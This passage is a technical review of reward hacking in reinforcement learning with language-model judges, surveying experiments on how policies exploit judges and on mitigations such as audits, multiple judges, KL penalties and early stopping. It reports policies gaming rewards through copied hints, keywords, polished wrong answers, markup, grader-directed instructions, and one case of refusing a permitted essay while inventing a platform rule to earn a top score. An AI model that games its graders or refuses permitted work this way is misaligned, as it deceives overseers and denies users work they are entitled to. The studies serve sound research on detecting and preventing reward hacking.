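Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. A simple rule-based verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong, and fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate on test prompts had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. These figures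 are averages over five seeds, with changes in the same direction for every seed, and each run used only 320 responses. But the researchers built this exploit into the task, and copying a hint is far easier than doing the task. The result shows how fast a common exploit can take over, but is little evidence of how often a language-model judge would allow one.

A monitor that uses only the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training cannot detect judge hacking, because this record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Detection therefore also requires a gold label.

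### Random and systematic errors

A judge can make many mistakes without giving the policy anything to exploit. Suppose it accepts wrong responses with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what else they contain. The average reward of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With error rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the average reward is only 0.5 higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, instead of 1. Individual updates become noisier and learning slows, but on average the policy still moves towards correct responses. If the reward were a judge's probability, the difference between its averages on correct and wrong responses would affect learning in the same way.

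*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. In one surveyed experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. But tolerance differs between models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy collapsed at 30 per cent.

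Systematic errors depend on features of the response, so the policy can learn to produce those features. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a rule that checks sums of decimal numbers. In two of their conditions, the rule accepted any response that contained a certain keyword. In one, the keyword was typical of a polite opening, and the policy learned to begin that way but still did the arithmetic. Since every response then earned the full reward, further training did little to improve the policy, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under the correct rule. In the other, the keyword was typical of program code. The policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

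The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes, and a policy could collapse even if the rule initially accepted very few wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage followed how often the policy used the keyword at the start, multiplied by the keyword's conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better a response with the keyword scored than its group. When the keyword worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

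### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang's experiments used the errors that real judges make. Two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were first trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions, then with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using groups of eight and no penalty for drifting from the initial policy. The only reward was the judge's Platt-scaled probability, computed from its output distribution, and the judges had no reference answer. The smaller policy was paired with each of seven judges and the larger with each of five, with two to four seeds per pairing.

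Averaged over seeds, the largest accuracy gain for any pairing at any point in training was 0.037 on 200 held-out problems. This is about one standard error and was the best of more than 20 evaluations. After 150 steps, accuracy was below its starting value in 10 of the 12 pairings. Even so, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, including from 0.57 to 0.91 under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

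The table shows results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 0.33 before this training. A wrong answer counts as accepted if its score exceeds a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
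| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Calibrating the scores before training did not prevent any of this, since Platt scaling does not change how a judge ranks the responses.

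A control run used the same recipe with reference answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judge's reward explains why this policy failed to improve under the judge. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero, so its failure to improve may be due to the short training. Short training does not explain its large losses under the weaker judges, because its accuracy stayed at 0.32 when reference answers supplied the reward.

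Accuracy on the training samples overstated how much the policy had improved. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on these samples rose from 0.51 to 0.74. When Wang tested the policy after 50 steps, its accuracy had risen by 0.23 if it sampled its tokens at random, as in training, but by only 0.035, which could be chance, if it always chose the most likely token. Most of the gain came from the policy more consistently writing the answers it already preferred. The same thing happened early in training under the gold reward, so the rise alone is not evidence of judge hacking.

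### What the accepted mistakes look like

Most of the 220 accepted answers from 11 pairings were ordinary wrong solutions. Of the 220, 127 followed a wrong plan, such as leaving out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The first section's example, in which the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong total of 31 pictures, is an arithmetic slip.

Another example shows where such answers come from. The task is to find a city's population, which is 12,000. Before reinforcement learning, both of the smaller policy's recorded attempts were wrong. The 3-billion-parameter judge scored them 0.15 and 0.32 and accepted the second, since its threshold was 0.24. After 22 training steps, the policy made an arithmetic slip, misapplied a condition and answered 1,550, which the judge scored 0.68. The judge accepted fluent wrong answers to this problem from the start, and training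 favoured the kind it scored highest. Wang chose this example by hand, but in the table above, every judge also accepted at least 16 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training.

Some answers counted as errors have the wrong gold label. In a check of 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the answer parser had marked wrong, 17 (5.7 per cent) were right. The parser had usually picked up a later number in the sentence. Twelve of the 17 came from the larger policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Correcting the labels slightly reduces the apparent hacking for that pairing and hardly changes it for the others.

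Other policies stopped producing anything like a solution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and rated each GSM8K response from 1 to 5. The policy began to fill its output with unnecessary markup, and its ratings rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. Evidently, a weak judge can reward nonsense even with a reference answer in the prompt and a graded scale. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment with a binary judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

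Ordinary mistakes may be the harder problem, because they can mislead more than one judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy with five seeds. In three runs, the share of responses that the judge passed rose by 0.16 to 0.21 without a significant change in accuracy, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. When a Qwen judge not used in the reward assessed the same answers, its false-positive rate rose from 0.35 to above 0.60 for the hacked runs but did not rise for an unhacked one. In Wang's runs, exploits found against the smallest Qwen judge barely worked on a Llama judge, while those found against the two larger Qwen judges partly worked.

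### Does a more accurate judge prevent it?

Policies hacked more accurate judges less deeply. Wang measured depth as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate by late in training, divided by the largest possible rise, which is 1 minus the initial rate. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, which is 0.31 out of a possible 0.84, so the depth was 0.37. Over the 12 pairings of policy and judge, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's initial AUC was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow, because the pairings share policies and judges.

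Hacking may instead depend on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues, in their work on debate, find that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker. Wang compared two pairings, chosen in advance, to separate this explanation from the judge's own accuracy. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger gap in strength, but it reached a depth of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. This favours the judge's accuracy, though 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiments barely test the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy.

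A judge's size is an unreliable proxy for its accuracy. Within each family of models, the larger judge was hacked less deeply, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence outside mathematics, on medical and scientific questions. One judge agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and another agreed 92 per cent of the time. With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's assessment improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger judge, the reward and the panel's assessment stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the criteria that this judge newly credited during training.

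High test accuracy can also be misleading, because a judge may be right about nearly every normal response and still accept a degenerate one that almost never appears in the test data.

### Which exploit comes first?

For a policy to learn such a degenerate pattern, it has to produce the pattern and the judge has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

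$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the initial policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts such responses. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded responses with this pattern in the first step.

In one experiment, the policy made an unsupported claim of authority in 2.1 per cent of its responses, and the judge accepted such claims 61 per cent of the time. In another 0.6 per cent of responses, the policy claimed to be correct and appeared to justify the claim but showed no working, and the judge accepted these 90 per cent of the time. With 256 responses per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted responses per step, was 3.3 for the first pattern and 1.35 for the second. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the judge was more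 likely to accept the second.

In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics against seven judges. The judges saw the reference answer and returned hard verdicts, which were the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, including meaningless symbols, bare assertions of correctness and instructions to the grader. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of accepted wrong responses showing it rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

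The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in 2. Six additional runs each had two patterns, one more frequent and the other with a higher false-positive rate. In all six, the policy again exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation would begin, with half the exposure corresponding to roughly twice as many steps.

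Higher general accuracy did not protect the judge from exploitation. Two judges had balanced accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. This is compatible with Wang's correlation, because the exploits there were ordinary wrong solutions, which were already in the sample used to measure AUC. A sample of ordinary answers is far less informative about patterns it hardly includes.

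Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. In six runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate spread later. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's mean reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often still has a positive advantage.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base policy showed any of these patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns through fine-tuning. The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments and 3 to 3.8 per cent in the six additional runs. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is strong evidence about which available exploit a policy finds first, but weak evidence about how often policies of this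 size find one without seeding.

### Why hard prompts?

Each of the four main judges was used to train the policy on two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. The base policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, 14.7 per cent of the time on average.

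The advantage formula suggests why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, an accepted response has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor 7/8 appears because the software divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses $G-1$ instead of $G$. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of responses to hard problems and 64 per cent of responses to easy ones. An accepted response then has an advantage of 1.87 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so an accepted exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

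But the judge also rejects some responses with the pattern, and these get negative advantages. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time, the average advantage is about +1.03 on a hard problem and −0.06 on an easy one. On easy problems the policy does just as well by solving the problem, so the exploit brings no benefit. In another run, a pattern with a false-positive rate of 30 per cent had the highest exposure but did not spread where the average acceptance was 26 per cent. In a secondary analysis, the average advantage multiplied by $\hat p$ was a slightly better predictor than exposure. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which could explain some of the contrast between them.

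### From verdicts to probabilities

Lyu and colleagues did not test graded rewards, so what follows is an inference from the GRPO formula. Let a pattern occur in a share $f$ of the responses to a prompt, let $m$ be the mean judge probability of those responses, and let $\bar m$ be the mean over all responses. In a group of $G$ independent responses, the expected sum of the pattern's advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, is

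$$(G-1)\,f\,(m-\bar m)$$

The mean excess reward replaces the false-positive rate (FPR). It is the judge's average probability for the pattern, $m$, minus its average over all responses to the prompt, $\bar m$. For hard verdicts, $m$ is the FPR and $\bar m$ is $q$, so the expression has the same numerator as the one above.

Suppose a confident style appears in 20 per cent of responses and gets a mean judge probability of 0.65, when the overall mean is 0.55. Its frequency times its excess over the overall mean is 0.02. For a meaningless string that appears once in 10,000 responses and gets 0.99, the same product is 0.000044, about 450 times smaller. This may be why Wang's policies, which nobody had seeded with exploits, mostly learned to write fluent but incorrect responses.

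Using the judge's probability as the reward also reinforces patterns that never pass a threshold. If most responses to a hard prompt get 0.20, a wrong one at 0.40 is clearly favored, while a verdict with a threshold of 0.5 would reject both. Small changes that raise the score from 0.40 to 0.45 are rewarded too, so a policy could approach an exploit gradually instead of having to find a complete one by chance. On the other hand, a barely accepted response gets 0.55 instead of the full reward. In the runs of Egashira and colleagues, the keyword that worked half the time failed, which indirectly supports the idea that the average reward matters, although each verdict there was still 0 or 1. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. In the safety runs with Jev, harmful responses that the judge confidently passed became more common under the binary reward and less common under the probability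 reward.

### What changes when a checker is present

None of the experiments in this section added a judge's reward to a checker's. The same calculation shows what to expect if the total reward is $c_i + w\,p_i$. Take a pattern that consists of wrong answers, on a prompt where the policy is right with probability $a$. Its push becomes

$$(G-1)\,f\,\big[w\,(m-\bar m) - a\big]$$

so training favours the pattern only if $w(m-\bar m) > a$. This is the earlier condition for a weighted sum, averaged over many groups. With a weight of 0.5 and an excess of 0.4, the policy has to be right less than 20 per cent of the time.

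Dividing by the standard deviation can make the judge's reward outweigh the checker's. Suppose a polished mistake has an excess of 0.4 in every group and the judge's weight is only 0.1. A third of the groups contain no correct answer, and in the others half the responses are correct. Without the division, the mistake's average advantage is +0.04 in the groups with no correct answer and −0.46 in the others, or −0.29 overall. With the division, the judge's weight cancels in the groups where every response fails. If the judge probabilities in those groups have a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages become about +2 and −0.92, or +0.05 overall. The policy would then slowly learn to write more polished mistakes, even though a correct answer adds ten times as much reward as the judge can.

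The checker also does not prevent exploits that leave the final answer intact. A policy that solves the problem and then adds a confident assurance, or markup that the judge scores highly, still gets the checker's full reward. Gating does not help either, because these responses pass the check. Accuracy would not reveal this hacking, which could defeat the judge's purpose in a run that adds one to improve explanations.

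No one has tested how severe hacking becomes in a mixed run, or whether exposure or the judge's AUC would still predict its severity. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues' semi-supervised runs, where a single policy sometimes kept exploiting the judge on unlabelled questions while still solving labelled ones.

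## What reduces the exploitation?

Gating and a checker's reward limit how much a policy can earn from the judge's errors. A better judge also helps, but in the longest experiment a policy eventually learned to write responses that deceived much stronger models too. Checking a well-chosen fraction of responses with a reliable verifier almost eliminated hacking in two coding environments. Limiting optimisation with a penalty for drifting from the initial policy, the traditional safeguard, did not prevent hacking. Nearly all of these tests used the judge or another imperfect check as the only reward.

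### Judges that reason before rating

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the gold judge. It rated responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on these ratings to act as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a rating directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the expected rating under the judge's output distribution.

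Policies trained with non-reasoning judges of every size ended up severely hacking the reward. Most reached the maximum rating of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's ratings fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's ratings kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

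The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of responses did not predict this difference. The table gives their agreement with the gold judge before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

| Judge | Agreement | Outcome under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Hacking |
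| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High ratings |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High ratings |

Longer reasoning by the judge also reduced the exploitation. Among 8-billion-parameter judges, policies hacked the one that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than the one that wrote 200. Policies trained with either judge were rated lower than those trained with the judge that wrote about 980.

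But the high ratings did not reflect good answers. In one case, the Llama-3.1-8B policy refused to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a marker suggesting the response had ended, praised its own refusal and invented a rule against writing essays. The gold judge gave this a 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in more than 100 responses they inspected. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down responses crafted to get a high score, and further changes to the prompt did not help.

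The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6 per cent for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 and 86.2 per cent in the same two categories, close to OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen policies scored much lower.

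The reasoning judges therefore changed what the policy had to do to get a high rating, but did not make the rating trustworthy. Because they had learned to imitate the gold judge, exploits that worked on them could be expected to work on the gold judge too, though this does not explain why the exploits also worked on GPT-4.1. Training against Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode on, but without the fine-tuning, led to very little improvement under the gold judge. Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. Serving them took four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as training the policy.

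### Can a cheap judge be good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions, computing the reward from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on rubric criteria. They compared 12 judges, and three frontier models from different companies graded the trained policies. The table shows scores on HealthBench, the medical set, for some of the judges. F1 combines precision and recall, measured against the three graders' verdicts.

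| Judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The largest policy improved when trained with 11 of the 12 judges, and a more accurate judge did not always produce a larger improvement. Averaged over the three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95 per cent of the improvement from the best judge in each comparison. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B and 133 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three graders.

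Training more often harmed the smaller policies. On HealthBench, seven of the 11 judges tested with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy left it worse than before training, as did four of the eight tested with the 4-billion-parameter policy. When the smallest policy was trained with LFM2 as the judge, its average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps. Plesner and colleagues did not test for judge hacking, and they could not separate the judges' effects from chance variation between runs.

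### Why the two studies differ

Training length is probably part of the explanation. Plesner and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 100 steps and the others about 50, whereas the Llama policy began using its strategy heavily only after 700. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used similar medical questions and trained for longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that a 100-step run would have missed. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Short training is not always safe, though. Wang's smaller policy lost much of its accuracy within 150 steps when trained against the weakest judges.

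The form of the reward also matters. A fabricated policy can get a high score from a judge that gives one overall rating, but it is less likely to satisfy a rubric of a dozen separate criteria, such as whether the response names a warning sign or recommends a test. Judges can still credit rubric criteria wrongly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 criteria that the judge credited but a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36 per cent of these cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29 per cent, the response matched the topic or a related idea but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

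A rubric can also omit things that matter. Gupta and Joshi report that, even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, models that assessed overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Plesner and colleagues' graders scored the policies against the same kind of rubrics used in training, so their scores could miss a similar loss of overall quality.

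The studies also measured different outcomes. Their results are compatible because a policy can improve overall while a growing part of its reward comes from errors. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, for example, still had three quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench at step 450. A cheap judge can be adequate for a short run with detailed rubrics and a reasonably capable policy, but this is little evidence about long runs or rewards based on a single rating.

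### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A trainer who cannot afford a strong judge for every response can reserve it for difficult cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this with a reward model that compares two responses and estimates the difference in their rewards. It also computes an uncertainty $u_{ij}$, which grows as the pair's internal representation moves away from the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\bar u$, DeepSeek-R1 compares the pair instead:

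$$d_{ij}=\begin{cases}\text{the reward model's estimate} & \text{if } u_{ij}\le\bar u\\ \pm\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\ \text{or}\ 0 & \text{if } u_{ij}>\bar u\end{cases} \qquad A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d_{ij}$$

The sign depends on which response DeepSeek-R1 prefers, and a tie counts as zero. The advantage of a response is its average difference from the other $K-1$ responses in its group. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the strong judge's verdicts have a large effect on the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a lost comparison counts as −4.6. In a group of four, a response that the reward model prefers to two others by 0.5 each, but that loses to the third, would have an advantage of −1.2.

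On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs that include misleading differences in style, the reward model alone chose the better response in 68.0 per cent of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44 per cent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent when the same number were sent at random. The gain in policy training was smaller. The trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1 per cent without DeepSeek-R1, 29.8 per cent when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18 per cent of comparisons during training, and 28.5 per cent when it judged about as many chosen at random. The paper reports one result per setting and does not measure reward hacking during training.

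If DeepSeek-R1 had judged every RM-Bench pair, accuracy would have been 88.1 per cent. The remaining gap to that figure comes entirely from pairs on which the reward model was confident, which were never sent to the strong judge. Training makes this weakness worse. A mistake that looks unfamiliar goes to the strong judge and loses its reward, while a fluent solution with one wrong step may look like ordinary training data and keep its reward. The policy then makes fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, so a growing share of its errors never reach the strong judge. In the Jev safety runs, too, a second judge could not correct confident misses because it never received them.

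### Auditing responses that pass

An audit can select responses by how much they affect the policy update instead of by how uncertain the first judge is. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GRPO and a weak check that the policy had already learned to exploit. In its LeetCode environment, a response could supply its own test function, which the weak check would run, while the strong verifier ran the real tests. A hack is a response that passes the weak check but fails the strong verifier.

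Their method audits responses that pass the quick check, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes. It audits every pass in a group before moving to the next, and stops once it has checked a fixed fraction of all passes in the batch. It starts with these groups because a hack gains most when few other responses pass, as on Lyu and colleagues' hard prompts. In a group of 16, a hack's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass and 0.56 if 12 responses pass.

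A caught hack needs a lower reward than an ordinary failure. Suppose passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and the only pass in a group of four is a hack. The group's sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the hack's advantage is +1.5 and the others have −0.5. If the audit lowers the hack's reward to 0, all four rewards tie and the group has no effect. If the audit lowers it to −1, the advantages become −1.5 and +0.5, so the update discourages the hack as strongly as it would have reinforced it. If passing earns $a$ and failing earns $b$, the reward that produces this reversal is $2b-a$. In the LeetCode runs, passing earned 3.5 and failing earned 0.5, so a caught hack received −2.5.

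The policy, Qwen3-4B, began with hacks in 24 per cent of its responses and trained for another 40 steps. The table shows the percentage of hacks in the last ten steps. In the second to fourth rows, the audits covered about a third of the passes.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4 |
| Individual passes at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8 |
| Whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7 |
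| Whole groups, fewest passes first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1 |

Both the choice of groups and the penalty were necessary under a limited budget. Even auditing every pass did not reliably stop hacking when a caught hack received the same reward as a failed solution. Correct solutions that also supplied their own test function still earned full reward, which probably reinforced the habit. The method needed about half as many strong checks as random auditing, because the number of passes fell as the hacks disappeared. But it failed when it could check only a tenth of the passes, and hacks remained at 40 and 45 per cent in two runs.

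Removing hacks did not detectably improve the LeetCode policy's accuracy on new problems. In the other environment, an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code, accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points higher with Li and colleagues' rule than with random group audits (one seed). They also compared their rule with random audits of individual passes, where each correction is enlarged to make up for missed hacks. With a budget of 28 per cent, a caught hack then receives −5.94 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with their rule, apparently because a few very large corrections made the updates noisy. Checking every pass, with the −0.8 penalty, gave about the same accuracy as their rule.

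These runs were short, and the strong verifier was reliable and required few resources. The rewards were also close to binary, so the method needs adapting for judge probabilities. If an audit flags a response that the judge gave probability $r$, and the others in its group average $m$, a trainer who does not divide by the standard deviation can reverse the response's advantage exactly by replacing $r$ with $2m-r$. In the earlier group of eight, the polished mistake scored 0.90 and the others averaged 0.57, so its reward would become 0.24. Li and colleagues did not test such a correction on judge probabilities. An audit by a second language model would also miss the errors that model cannot detect, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

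### Penalising drift

Many training methods subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and its initial version from the average reward. With an unnormalised reward, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. A response thus becomes common only if its reward makes up for its initial rarity.

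The penalty is better at preventing strange outputs than common errors, as the earlier group of eight shows. Suppose the initial policy writes correct responses scored 0.80 with probability 37.5 per cent, plainly wrong ones scored 0.40 with probability 50 per cent, and polished mistakes scored 0.90 with probability 12.5 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is right 44 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, this rises to 58 per cent, but with $\beta = 0.01$ nearly every response is a polished mistake. Choosing a good $\beta$ therefore requires gold labels. A meaningless string that starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 0.99 would still have a probability of only about four in a million at $\beta = 0.2$.

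Liu and colleagues tested the penalty with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge at every weight. They note that this agrees with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which also used a stronger model as the gold standard and found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

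### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, a trainer can keep the checkpoint that scores best on gold labels. For the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, that was step 200, which scored 0.293 on HealthBench, higher than step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316, so stopping early would not have made up for the weaker judge. In Wang's experiments, no pairing of policy and judge clearly improved at any point, so there was almost no gain to keep.

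The training reward usually keeps rising, so it doesn't help in choosing when to stop. Small gold sets are also unreliable. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, the difference between two independent evaluations has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 200 answers each and 2.5 with 800. Picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance, so the final estimate should come from fresh problems.

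*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping signal that needs no gold labels, the self-internalization gap. The trainer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and samples responses. The gap is the average per-token log-probability that the policy gives these responses without the rubric, minus the average with it. It rises towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when the scores did. This is promising, but all four runs used the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the method requires a rubric.

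### Using several judges

Using several judges reduces exploitation to the extent that their errors differ. If two judges each accept 30 per cent of wrong responses and their errors are independent, both accept only 9 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent if they make the same errors.

How the trainer combines the scores also matters. Suppose a correct response gets 0.70 from both judges, while an exploit gets 0.99 from one and 0.50 from the other. The exploit has the higher average, 0.745, but the lower minimum, 0.50. Taking the minimum is stricter, but it also penalises good responses that either judge undervalues.

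In Shen and colleagues' runs, a prompted judge and a trained reranker worked better together than either did alone, which offers some support for combining different kinds of judge. But several prompted language models may be less independent than they appear. The weak and strong rubric judges failed in the same ways, and the Llama policy's exploit against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge also worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues suggest ensembles of judges or prompts as future work. Each additional judge also requires another evaluation of every response.

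### What to measure during a run

The basic check is to compare the judge's average reward with gold accuracy on the same fresh responses at regular intervals. Hacking is likely if the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls. In a run that combines a judge with a checker, the gold labels should include the kinds of prompt on which the judge decides the reward, because accuracy measured by the checker on labelled problems could look good while the policy exploits the judge on unlabelled ones.

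A rising false-positive rate may mean that the judge is becoming easier to fool, but the rate can also rise because the policy has eliminated the easy errors first. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are wrong at first and the judge accepts 18 of them. Later, only 30 of 100 are wrong and the judge accepts 15. The false-positive rate has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, although the judge accepts fewer mistakes. If the number of accepted mistakes per 100 responses rises as well, exploitation is a more likely explanation.

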